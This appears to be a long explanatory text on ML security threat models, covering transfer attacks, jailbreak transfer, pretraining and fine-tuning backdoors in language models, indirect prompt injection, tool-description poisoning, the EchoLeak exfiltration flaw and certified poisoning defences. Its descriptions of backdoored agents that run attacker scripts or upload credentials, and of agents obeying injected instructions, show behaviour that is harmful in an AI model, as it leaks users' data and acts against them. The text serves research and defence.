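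### How severity scores treat reading

Security engineers allow for serious harm from reading alone. Many of them rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, the US non-profit that owns CVSS, defines a high loss of confidentiality as either the disclosure of everything in the affected component or a partial disclosure that has a direct, serious impact, such as that of an administrator's password or private encryption keys.

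In version 3.1, the main score combines the damage a flaw does with how easy it is to exploit. The damage starts from the losses of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A):

loss = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

Each of C, I and A is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. If the flaw affects only the component that contains it, then

impact = 6.42 × loss

Exploitability is the product of a constant and four values, which represent where the attacker can attack from, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether another user has to do something. For a flaw that anyone can exploit over a network without special conditions, privileges or help,

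exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The score is the sum of impact and exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the same formulas and rounding rule as FIRST's specification. For this kind of flaw, the results are:

| What the victim loses | Loss | Impact | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some confidentiality | 0.22 | 1.41 | 5.3 | Medium |
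| All confidentiality | 0.56 | 3.60 | 7.5 | High |
| All integrity | 0.56 | 3.60 | 7.5 | High |
| All integrity and availability | 0.806 | 5.18 | 9.1 | Critical |
| All three | 0.915 | 5.87 | 9.8 | Critical |

The formula treats the three properties identically, so a flaw that lets an attacker read everything scores the same as one that lets them corrupt everything. A flaw that allows writing scores higher only when it damages more than one property.

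In practice, reading often leads to serious harm, as with the spam filter. Reading alone affects only confidentiality, which limits the CVSS score of a read-only flaw. The maximum is 8.6, even if the flaw also exposes data beyond the component that contains it, which CVSS scores with a different formula. The "critical" rating starts at 9.0, so a flaw that only exposes information cannot reach it.

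FIRST's definition of a low loss also fits some attacks on models. A loss is low when the attacker obtains some restricted information but can't control what they get, and the disclosure does no direct, serious harm. The ChatGPT attack might qualify, since the attackers couldn't choose which passages the model produced. Stealing the weights would be a high loss. The kind of access doesn't determine how serious the loss is, so an analyst has to judge what the information is worth.

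CVSS measures severity rather than overall risk. Analysts set the main score as if the attacker has already found the flaw, without considering how many customers the product has or whether lives are at stake. FIRST also tells them to count only what an attack adds to the attacker's existing access. If someone who could already read a system gains the ability to write to it, the analyst scores the loss of integrity and rates the confidentiality impact as none.

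The calculations above apply only to CVSS 3.1. The current version, CVSS 4.0, came out in November 2023. According to *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, it rates effects on the vulnerable system separately from effects on other systems. The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) reports that critics thought version 3.1 poorly represented threats to health and human safety, and that version 4.0 adds an optional measure of safety.

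### Using a copy to plan an attack

FIRST's example of the administrator's password shows that read access can quickly lead to write access. Someone who finds the password in a log can sign in and change whatever the administrator can. In machine learning, an attacker can also use what they have read to work out which change to make.

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misjudges it. To find a good alteration, the attacker needs to know how each part of the input affects the model's output, which is easy to calculate from the weights. An attacker without the weights can make the calculation on a copy of the model instead. An input that fools the copy often fools the original too, which researchers call transfer.

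The copy doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose a classifier detects stop signs in images of 1,000 pixels. It works like the logistic regression described earlier, with a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1 on each pixel. For one image, the log-odds are 1, so the classifier gives a 73% probability that it shows a stop sign. The attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.02.

An attacker with the real weights lowers every pixel that has a positive weight and raises every pixel that has a negative one. Each change reduces the log-odds by 0.002, so all 1,000 reduce them by 2, which lowers the classifier's confidence to 27%. If the attacker instead has a copy with the right sign for only 800 of the weights, the 800 correct changes reduce the log-odds by 1.6 and the 200 wrong ones raise them by 0.4. The log-odds fall to −0.2 and the confidence to 45%, so the classifier no longer labels the image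 a stop sign.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the log-odds by only about 0.06, so an imperfect copy is far more useful to an attacker than no copy.

For a neural network, the attacker can use the fast gradient method. If x is the input, y is the output that the attacker wants to disrupt, and J measures how far the model is from producing y, then the altered input is

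x* = x + ε × sign(∇J(x, y))

The gradient ∇J shows which way to change each pixel to increase J, and ε is the size of the change. This version uses only the gradient's signs, so the attack works as well on the original as on the copy whenever their gradients have the same signs, even if the magnitudes are quite different.

### Eavesdropping on game-playing agents

Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much an attacker has to observe for a transfer attack to work. They attacked agents that play the Atari games Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. At each step, the agent receives the state of the game (the last four frames on the screen), chooses an action, and receives a reward if it has scored.

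The agents were trained with two common methods, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A DQN estimates how much reward each possible action will eventually bring, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO adjusts the agent's policy directly, in small steps.

The usual way to attack such an agent without its weights was to train a second agent, or surrogate, on the same game. Inkawhich and colleagues thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker could do this, since a company may keep its agent's environment private. Their attacker can't interact with the game and has to learn by watching the agent play. They defined four levels of eavesdropping and trained a different kind of proxy model, standing in for the agent, at each of the first three:

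| The attacker sees | Proxy model | What the proxy learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| States only | "Psychic" | The next frame |
| States and rewards | "Assessor" | The total future reward from the current state, with later rewards counting for less |
| States and actions | "Imitator" | The agent's next action |
| States, rewards and actions | Any of the above | As above, with extra models to choose when to attack |

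The imitator is an example of behavioural cloning. The other two proxies don't learn to play. The psychic outputs a picture, and the assessor outputs a single number.

The attackers trained each proxy on recordings of the trained agent's play, in batches of 100,000 examples. They then used the proxy's gradients to alter every frame before it reached the agent. They tried five sizes of change for each game and averaged the agent's score over ten plays at each size.

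Even small amounts of random noise made ordinary agents play much worse, so an attack might have succeeded merely by adding noise. To rule this out, the researchers first trained the agents to cope with random noise and then ran the attacks on them.

The imitators did about as well as the surrogates in all four games, against both DQN and PPO agents, so watching the agent's actions was nearly as useful to the attacker as being able to train in its environment. Assessors generally needed larger changes to do as much damage, perhaps because exact future rewards are hard to predict when the agent scores only occasionally.

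Psychics were usually the weakest attackers, as expected, because they see neither actions nor rewards. But in Breakout they roughly matched the imitators and surrogates. Everything on the screen in that game follows predictably from what the player does, so a model that predicts the next frame also learns a good deal about the agent's choices. The player's actions determine less of what happens in Pong, where the game controls the other paddle.

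These results suggest that a proxy doesn't have to do the same task as its target. Inkawhich and colleagues propose that, for an attack to transfer, the two models need only respond to similar features of the input, so that their gradients have similar shapes. Images of which parts of the screen influenced each model supported this, since the imitator's were the closest to the agent's. Researchers had previously explained transfer by similarities between the boundaries that two models draw between their possible outputs, but a psychic and a DQN agent have no such boundaries in common.

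An attacker who sees all three signals can also choose when to interfere. In Pong, the agent's actions matter little while the ball is far away. The attackers used a version of the psychic to predict the next frame after each possible action, and an assessor to estimate the value of each predicted frame. They altered the frame when these values differed a lot, because the agent's choice mattered then. This did clearly more damage than altering frames at random moments, but less than an older method that used a surrogate to choose the moments.

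### What the eavesdropper adds

Inkawhich and colleagues assume that this attacker can intercept and change the frames the agent receives, which is tampering access to the agent's inputs, even though the word "snooping" suggests a passive reader. Without that access, the attacker could still train a model that imitates the agent very well, but could not change how the agent plays.

Every attacker in the study can alter frames, and they differ only in how much they can observe, so the experiments show what reading adds to tampering. An attacker who can change frames freely could do harm without reading them, by replacing them all with a blank screen. Reading lets the attacker do damage with changes that are small, and sometimes infrequent, and so harder to detect.

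This matters for defenders who treat reading and tampering as separate problems. Encrypting the agent's actions would keep the attacker from training an imitator, but in a game like Breakout the attacker might do just as well with a psychic. Preventing changes to the frames would stop all of these attacks, whatever the attacker has learned.

### Transfer between larger models

Atari agents are small, and attacks have transferred less consistently to large commercial models. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues searched for strings of seemingly meaningless characters that made open language models comply with harmful requests. They then added the same strings to requests to commercial models. By trying several strings for each request, they got GPT-3.5 to comply with 87% of requests and GPT-4 with 47%, but Claude 2 with only 2%.

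They suggested that the difference arose because one of the open models, Vicuna, had learned from users' conversations with ChatGPT. This made Vicuna a rough copy of OpenAI's model and a worse guide to Anthropic's, which fits the account of copying above.

Jailbreak images can be harder to transfer between models. In 2024, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues tried to jailbreak more than 40 open models that accept both images and text. Images optimised against one model, or against several at once, almost never worked on a different one. They found partial transfer only between nearly identical models, such as two versions of the same model from different points in its training.

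An attacker with a more modest aim can succeed more often. In 2025, Zhaoyi Li and colleagues altered pictures so that GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1 would describe them as showing something else, and reported success rates above 90%. They designed the changes using open image models, without needing the weights of the commercial ones. Making a model misdescribe a picture is presumably easier than making it obey a request it has learned to refuse.

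In all three studies, the researchers themselves sent the altered text or pictures to the models, so they needed only query access. An attacker who wants to mislead someone else's model also has to get the picture to that model, for instance by posting it on a web page the model will read.

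## What does an attacker gain by adding data?

Posting a picture on a web page for someone else's model to read is a form of injection. Adding data to an ordinary program usually gains an attacker little. A shop's website stores and displays a customer's review, but the review doesn't affect how the shop calculates prices. Sometimes added data does change what a program does, as when a database runs commands that someone typed into a search box. Engineers treat this as a bug and can fix it by passing commands and data to the database separately.

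Machine learning has no equally clean fix. Training data is supposed to change a model's behaviour, so a developer can't prevent it from doing so and still have the model learn. A deployed language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as a single text, and may follow an instruction wherever it appears. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call the ability to contribute data without reading the rest "uniquely prevalent, and devastating, for AI". The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the victim's servers, only a place where the system accepts outside material.

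### What a backdoor requires

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears in its input. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues analyse an image classifier that screens online adverts for racist or extremist content. The attacker wants it to approve any advert that carries a certain pattern of visual noise, too faint for people to notice. This takes two steps:

1. Before training, the attacker gets the pattern into some of the adverts labelled "benign", so that the classifier learns to associate the two.
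2. After deployment, the attacker overlays the pattern on a prohibited advert and submits it.

An attacker who completes only the first step, perhaps because they can't afford the advertising space for the second, has a backdoor but no way to use it. If they complete only the second step, the pattern has no special effect on the classifier.

There are several ways to carry out the first step. The attacker could publish a dataset and hope the company uses it, or break into the servers that store the images. They could also compromise the software that randomly varies images just before training, where they could make large changes because developers rarely save or review the varied images. But if the company retrains on adverts that customers submit, the attacker can simply send in harmless adverts that carry the pattern. The minimum is therefore

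R = {contribute to the training data, make limited changes to inputs at deployment}

The second requirement applies only if the attacker has to put the trigger into the input. In some recent experiments, the trigger appears without the attacker's help. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses file paths that contain the name of the AI company Anthropic, which an agent would come across during ordinary work on that company's machines. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is a system date in 2026. With triggers like these, an attacker doesn't need access to inputs at deployment, and contributing to the training data can be enough. However, the attacker can't control exactly when the backdoor activates.

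### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported evidence against the assumption that larger models are safer from poisoning. The assumption followed from how researchers used to measure poisoning, as a percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more data, so an attacker would have to supply more poison to reach the same percentage.

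In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size had about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, so the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of data. They trained three models for each combination, for a total of 72.

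Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. This was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. Anthropic explains that someone could put such a phrase on a website to make models unusable when they retrieve its pages.

To measure success, the researchers compared what the models wrote after 300 test excerpts, with and without the trigger. They used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, which is high for gibberish. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016%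 for the largest.

In other tests, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

### Why clean data may not dilute a backdoor

In the spam filter example described earlier, 18 injected spam messages raised the score of the word "tender" from 0.09 to 0.50. If the archive had been ten times larger, with the same proportion of messages containing "tender", the same 18 messages would have raised the score only to 0.16. This suggests that extra clean data might weaken an attack, because ordinary messages containing the word dilute the effect of the injected ones.

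Now suppose the attacker invents a word and gets 20 messages containing it into the archive as legitimate mail. No other message contains the word, so its score before smoothing is

(0/S) / (0/S + 20/H) = 0

whatever the size of the archive. A backdoor trigger is like the invented word, since clean data rarely contains it and so does little to contradict what the poison teaches. A language model is far more complicated than a table of word scores, and Souly and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that larger models learn from fewer examples.

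Dilution does seem to protect a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison worsens a model's predictions on ordinary text. If ε is the share of the training data that is poisoned, the relative increase in perplexity is roughly

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where C and a are positive numbers that depend on the model and how long it has trained. For a given model, a smaller share therefore does less damage. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything needs a substantial share of the data, while one who wants a backdoor may need only a few hundred documents.

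### From a web page to a working backdoor

Souly and colleagues placed their documents directly in the training data and tested most of their backdoors before the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They didn't show that a backdoor planted in the original training data would survive that later training. In one experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic also cautions that the study's findings may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting data into the training set, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

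Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a public comment would get that far. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and simulated adding comments so as not to disturb real sites. Comments were possible on 3.4% of pages. Software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the added comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text. Multiplying these gives

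0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section, and an attacker could skip those pages. By the same figures, about 6,300 comments would be enough, provided that the sites accept them and the crawler visits those pages. But the simulated comments averaged under 40 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might do much less than 250 documents.

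Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish of the kind used in the 250-document study, but kept about two-thirds of false or biased claims. When they trained models on comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Airbus over Boeing, the models became biased in the same direction. Fine-tuning on clean data then removed most of this effect, leaving about 40% of it in a model with 65 million parameters and less than 15% in one with 709 million.

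Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous backdoor through the whole training process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. The attacker could rewrite this script at any time without changing the model again.

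For each test prompt, the researchers ran the agent 32 times and counted a success if it issued the malicious command at least once. The 4-billion-parameter agent did so on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters hidden in the prompt. The chance of success on a single run was lower, possibly as low as 8% with the file path and 0.3% with the rare string. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command.

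These results differ from those of Graf and colleagues in one important way. The file-path backdoor grew stronger with model size, succeeding on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model and 51.9% in the middle one. Perhaps clean fine-tuning corrects a general preference but leaves a backdoor intact because the clean data never includes the trigger.

The poison also worked far better when documents stated in ordinary prose which command went with the trigger than when sample conversations showed an assistant issuing the command. With the file-path trigger, the conversations had a success rate of only 3.2%. The advantage of ordinary prose is a problem for defenders because it is harder to filter out.

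Pallakonda and colleagues studied backdoors added during fine-tuning. Their attacker trains and publishes the whole model, and so has much more than injection access. When triggered, the backdoor makes an agent upload the user's credentials while carrying out a normal request. In 161 training runs, it never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data. Clean examples helped the attacker by teaching the model when to behave normally. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often uploaded credentials without the trigger, which would make the backdoor easier to discover.

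The table compares the three backdoors. The third column gives the number of poisoned documents or training examples.

| Study | Behaviour | Poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Produce gibberish | 250 | Worked at every model size, before later training |
| Hu and colleagues | Run the attacker's script | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts with a rare-string trigger, in a single training run |
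| Hu and colleagues | Run the attacker's script | 500,000 | 10.5% of prompts with a rare string, 92.7% with a file path |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Upload credentials | Under 750 | Never worked |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Upload credentials | About 1,000 or more | Often worked |

The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs depends on the target behaviour, the trigger and the training that follows, so the figure of 250 is not a general threshold. Still, a larger dataset doesn't necessarily protect a model.

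### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

An attacker can also inject data after deployment, without changing the model's weights. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read while working for someone else. Anthropic points out that any web page, embedded document or advert could carry such instructions to a browsing agent, which can then click buttons, fill in forms and download files.

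*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the risk with a public competition. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from its summary. An attack generally counted only if the assistant's final reply gave no sign of it.

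Across 41 scenarios, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even 0.5% is a problem if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would need 139 attempts for about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

But these attackers had more than injection access. They could read the conversation before writing their text, and they knew which action the agent had to take. A real attacker who emails a stranger usually knows neither, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks limited to one message.

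Newer models resist these attacks better. The competition has continued, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026, with scenarios including stolen data, deleted data and unwanted payments. The Decoder reports that, on a benchmark from Gray Swan, which runs the competition, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that, in its tests of agents' safety, Opus 5 improved most in resisting prompt injection. No attack succeeded in 129 tests of web browsing, but a true success rate of about 2% could produce that result by chance, and attackers may find methods that the tests didn't include.

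### Tools, retrieved documents and memory

An attacker can also hide instructions in tool descriptions, which become part of an agent's prompt. Many agents get these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside services, so whoever runs such a service can write them. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, examined seven applications and found that five didn't check descriptions for malicious content before use. They also cite a benchmark in which poisoned descriptions worked most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, succeeding 72.8% of the time.

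Users can miss an attack even when they are asked to approve each action. In Huang and colleagues' demonstration, the agent puts stolen credentials into an extra field of a tool request. The approval window contains the field, but the user has to scroll sideways to see it, and people who approve many requests a day may not do so.

Systems that retrieve documents before answering a question have a similar weakness. The attacker has to write a passage that the system will select for a given question and that will lead the model to the wrong answer. In 2024, Wei Zou and colleagues did this by starting each passage with the question itself, followed by text supporting a false answer. Five passages per question produced the false answer about 90% of the time, in collections of millions of texts. The size of the collection gave little protection because the system passed the model only the few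 passages that best matched the question.

An instruction on a web page may affect only one task, but an agent with a memory can carry it into later ones. Also in 2024, Zhaorun Chen and colleagues planted malicious examples in the memories and document stores of three kinds of agent. Their attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on average, with less than 0.1% of the records poisoned. Like the backdoor in the advert classifier, it needed both planted data and a trigger in the input, in this case a phrase in the user's request that made the agent retrieve the poisoned records.

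### How adding data can win read access

An attacker who can add data to a collection but can't read it may be able to instruct an agent that can read it. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy.

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential files. Following the instructions, it would put information from those files into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would request the image automatically, sending the information to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything, or even open the email.

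Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. It scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, above 8.6, the maximum under CVSS 3.1 for a flaw that only exposes information.

Adding one message to a mailbox let the outsider read documents that the employee could read. The attack requires an agent that takes in untrusted text, has access to private data and can send information out. The software developer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three stops the theft. For example, an agent that can't load outside images or contact outside addresses may still follow a malicious instruction, but it can't send the data to the attacker.

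A threat model that gives an outsider only injection access to a mailbox should also cover everything an agent can do after reading the mail. If the agent can delete files, the outsider may be able to delete them too.

### When a query becomes an injection

Like test messages to the spam filter, queries are also injections if they change the system for other users. This can happen when a provider trains on conversations or ratings, or when an agent stores information from one user in a memory it uses for others. A memory used only for the person who created it doesn't have this effect.

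The classification of an attacker's access can change later. If a provider keeps its logs and decides a year later to train on them, queries that had no effect on the model when they were sent become training data without further action by the attacker.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can use ratings to teach a model a false fact, even though users can only approve or disapprove of what the model itself has written. Suppose an attacker wants a model to believe in an invented animal called a wag. They ask the model to flip a coin and reply either that the wag is an African animal or that no such species exists. They then give the false reply a thumbs-up and the true one a thumbs-down. The coin flip matters because a model that already gave the false reply every time would learn little from the approval.

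The researchers simulated this process and trained Zephyr 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 ratings, 10% of them malicious. The share of false answers to multiple-choice questions about the invented entities rose from 5% to 51%, and to 65% when the attacker also added the question "What is a wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

They also tried to plant false financial news. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news in 73% of multiple-choice tests, up from 34% before the attack. As with backdoors, the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share.

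The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With 2,000 ratings, the model went back to its original answers about invented entities and financial news. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, only 16% of its answers contained the planted claim. The attack worked better on code. After training on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious, the model turned off a standard security check in 60% of its solutions to open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it contradict what it has learned.

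The experiment didn't test a commercial service, and a provider might discard unusual ratings or limit each account's influence. But it shows why a threat model can't classify customers as read-only just because they can't upload training data.

### What adding data can't do

An attacker who can only inject data can't remove or correct what is already there. If D is the original dataset and A is what the attacker adds, the result is

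D′ = D ∪ A

so every original record is still in D′. The attacker can outnumber these records or make the system select others, but can't stop them from having an effect. In the spam filter, the legitimate messages containing "tender" continued to hold down the word's score. An injected instruction likewise appears alongside the user's own request, and the attack works only if the model follows the attacker's text.

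This limit applies only to the data the attacker adds to. An agent that follows an injected instruction can still overwrite or delete files elsewhere.

The surviving records also help with recovery. If a developer has recorded where each item came from and can identify the attacker's contributions, they can delete A and retrain the model on D. But retraining a large model is expensive, and finding a few hundred documents among billions may be impractical. The developer also cannot undo what an agent has already done, such as sending confidential files to an outsider.

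## What does an attacker gain by changing or removing data?

An attacker with tampering access can remove original records as well as add new ones. For example, the median of the numbers 1 to 101 is 51. Adding ten huge values makes the median the 56th of 111 numbers, which is 56. Deleting the ten smallest numbers instead also raises the median to 56. Replacing the ten smallest with huge values raises it to 61. An attacker who could only add values would need to add twenty to get the same result.

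The spam filter follows the same pattern. In the earlier example, adding 18 spam messages that contain the word "tender" raised the word's score from 0.09 to 0.50. Deleting 18 legitimate messages that contain the word would also raise the score to 0.50. Relabelling those 18 messages as spam raised it to 0.91, because relabelling both removes 18 legitimate messages and adds 18 spam messages.

If D is the original dataset, R is what the attacker removes and A is what they add, the result is

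D′ = (D \ R) ∪ A

A developer who identifies the records an attacker added can delete them, but can't restore the records an attacker removed without a separate copy. Removals are also harder to notice than additions, because someone who searches the dataset may find a strange record but won't find a missing one.

### Contamination by adding and by removing

Statisticians call this kind of corruption contamination. In additive contamination, the data comes from a mixture of the true distribution p and a distribution q that the attacker chooses:

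(1 − η)p + ηq

where η is the attacker's share. In subtractive contamination, the attacker removes a share η of the true distribution, and the learner sees samples from what is left. Replacement contamination combines the two.

Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Learnability and Robustness*, asked whether someone who can estimate a distribution from clean data can still do so after an attack. If the attacker only adds data, they always can, up to an error proportional to η. The proposed method makes an estimate from every large subset of the data, at least one of which contains only genuine records, and picks the best one. It is far too slow to use, but it proves that the data still contain enough information to estimate the distribution to within that error.

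An attacker who removes data can make a learnable problem unlearnable. Ben-David and colleagues start with a family of distributions so varied that no finite number of samples is enough to learn them. They then give each distribution one extra value that appears often and identifies it, which makes learning easy because the learner only has to wait for that value. An attacker who deletes the value makes the problem impossible again, whereas one who can only add data can surround it with decoys but can't stop it from appearing. The researchers also prove that any family that stays learnable when an attacker removes data stays learnable when the attacker both adds and removes data.

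These results assume that the attacker commits to a plan before the sample is drawn. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) considers attackers who see the sample first, and finds that seeing it makes attackers who can only add data strictly more powerful. It also shows how to convert some removal attacks into injection attacks. Where a removal attacker would delete the values that distinguish a sample from one distribution, an injection attacker can add those values to a sample from another, so that the learner confuses the two distributions. Read access can therefore partly make up for an injection attacker's inability to remove data.

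### Malicious and nasty noise

Learning theorists who study classifiers make a similar distinction between malicious and nasty noise. In both, an attacker corrupts a share η of the labelled examples, on average. The examples the attacker may replace are chosen at random under malicious noise, whereas under nasty noise the attacker chooses them after reading the whole dataset. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe the malicious attacker as, roughly, adding bad examples to a smaller clean dataset, and the nasty attacker as first removing examples and then adding the same number of bad ones.

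Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved a limit on how much malicious noise any learner can withstand. As *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) states it, a learner that must keep its error rate down to ε can tolerate a corruption rate of at most

η = ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate of 10%, this is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a learner has 1,000 examples, 91 of them corrupt, and must choose between two rules that disagree on 10% of inputs. About 91 of the 909 genuine examples fall where the rules disagree, and they support the right rule. The attacker uses all 91 corrupt examples to support the wrong one. The evidence is tied, so the learner may pick the wrong rule and misjudge 10% of inputs.

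A nasty attacker with the same budget can cause more error. Suppose the two rules disagree on 18.2% of inputs, so that about 182 of the 1,000 examples support the right rule. The attacker relabels 91 of them, which leaves 91 supporting each rule. The error is now 2η, compared with η/(1 − η) for malicious noise, so a learner that must keep its error to 10% can tolerate only 5% nasty noise. Blanc and colleagues give these as the lowest achievable errors for learners that output a fixed rule, and note that randomized rules can do better.

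They asked whether nasty noise is harder than malicious noise for learners with realistic computing time, and found that this depends on whether the learner has to work for every possible distribution of inputs. If it does, the two kinds of noise are essentially equivalent. Whenever an efficient learner can tolerate malicious noise at some rate, another can tolerate nasty noise at the same rate, though with a somewhat larger error. This is because deleting examples amounts to changing the distribution of inputs, and the learner already has to work for any distribution.

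If the distribution is fixed in advance, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Blanc and colleagues construct a problem in which the learner has to recover a secret key from the examples. If an attacker can only add examples, they can contradict an example that reveals a bit of the key, but the learner sees both versions and knows that someone has interfered with that bit. An attacker who can replace examples can flip the bit without leaving a contradiction. For any ratio r, there is a problem of this kind that an efficient learner can solve despite malicious noise at some rate η, but on which no efficient learner reaches 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/r. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

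For learners that ignore contradictory examples, the gap shrinks to a factor of two, as with the median. An attacker who can only add data can match each replacement with two additions. The first repeats a genuine example's input with the opposite label, which cancels that example, and the second is the example the attacker wants.

These models match injection and tampering only loosely. An attacker who injects data into a real dataset doesn't displace genuine records, even at random, and often can't choose the labels. In the attack on SpamBayes, for instance, the filter always learned the attacker's messages as spam. An attacker with tampering access may not have read the whole dataset, and may not be limited to changing a fixed share of it. The theory also measures overall error, which a backdoor may hardly affect. Blanc and colleagues call their key-recovery problem artificial and leave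 open whether a natural problem would show such a gap.

### Guarantees against insertions and deletions

Some defences guarantee that a prediction will stay the same after up to a certain number of changes to the training data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the data into k partitions, train a classifier on each, and let the classifiers vote on every input. A hash function, which turns a record's content into a number, determines which partition the record joins. Since the number depends only on the record itself, inserting or deleting one record doesn't move any others, so it changes only one partition and at most one vote.

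Suppose 100 classifiers vote on a picture of a road sign. "Stop" gets 60 votes, "yield" gets 35, and other signs get 5. Each classifier that the attacker corrupts can switch its vote from "stop" to "yield", which narrows the gap by two. After 12 switches the vote is 48 to 47, so the result is safe against any 12 insertions or deletions. If n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, the guaranteed number is

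ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂) / 2⌋

except that a rule for breaking ties can lower it slightly.

Changing a record counts as a deletion and an insertion. The new version usually has a different hash, so one partition loses the original and another gains the replacement, which may let the attacker corrupt two votes. A guarantee that covers 12 insertions or deletions therefore covers only six modifications.

Levine and Feizi could guarantee that more than 500 insertions or deletions would not change the prediction for at least half of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The figure was 20 for a set of German traffic signs and nine for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. A modification counts as one deletion and one insertion, so these guarantees cover about 250, ten and four modifications.

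Label changes don't have to count double if the hash ignores the label, because a relabeled image then stays in the same partition. Levine and Feizi used this in a version of their defense for attackers who can change only labels. Since the images are safe from tampering, each classifier can also learn from all of them without their labels, which makes it more accurate. Under this narrower threat model, the guarantees rose to over 600 label changes on MNIST, over 300 on CIFAR-10 and 176 on the traffic signs.

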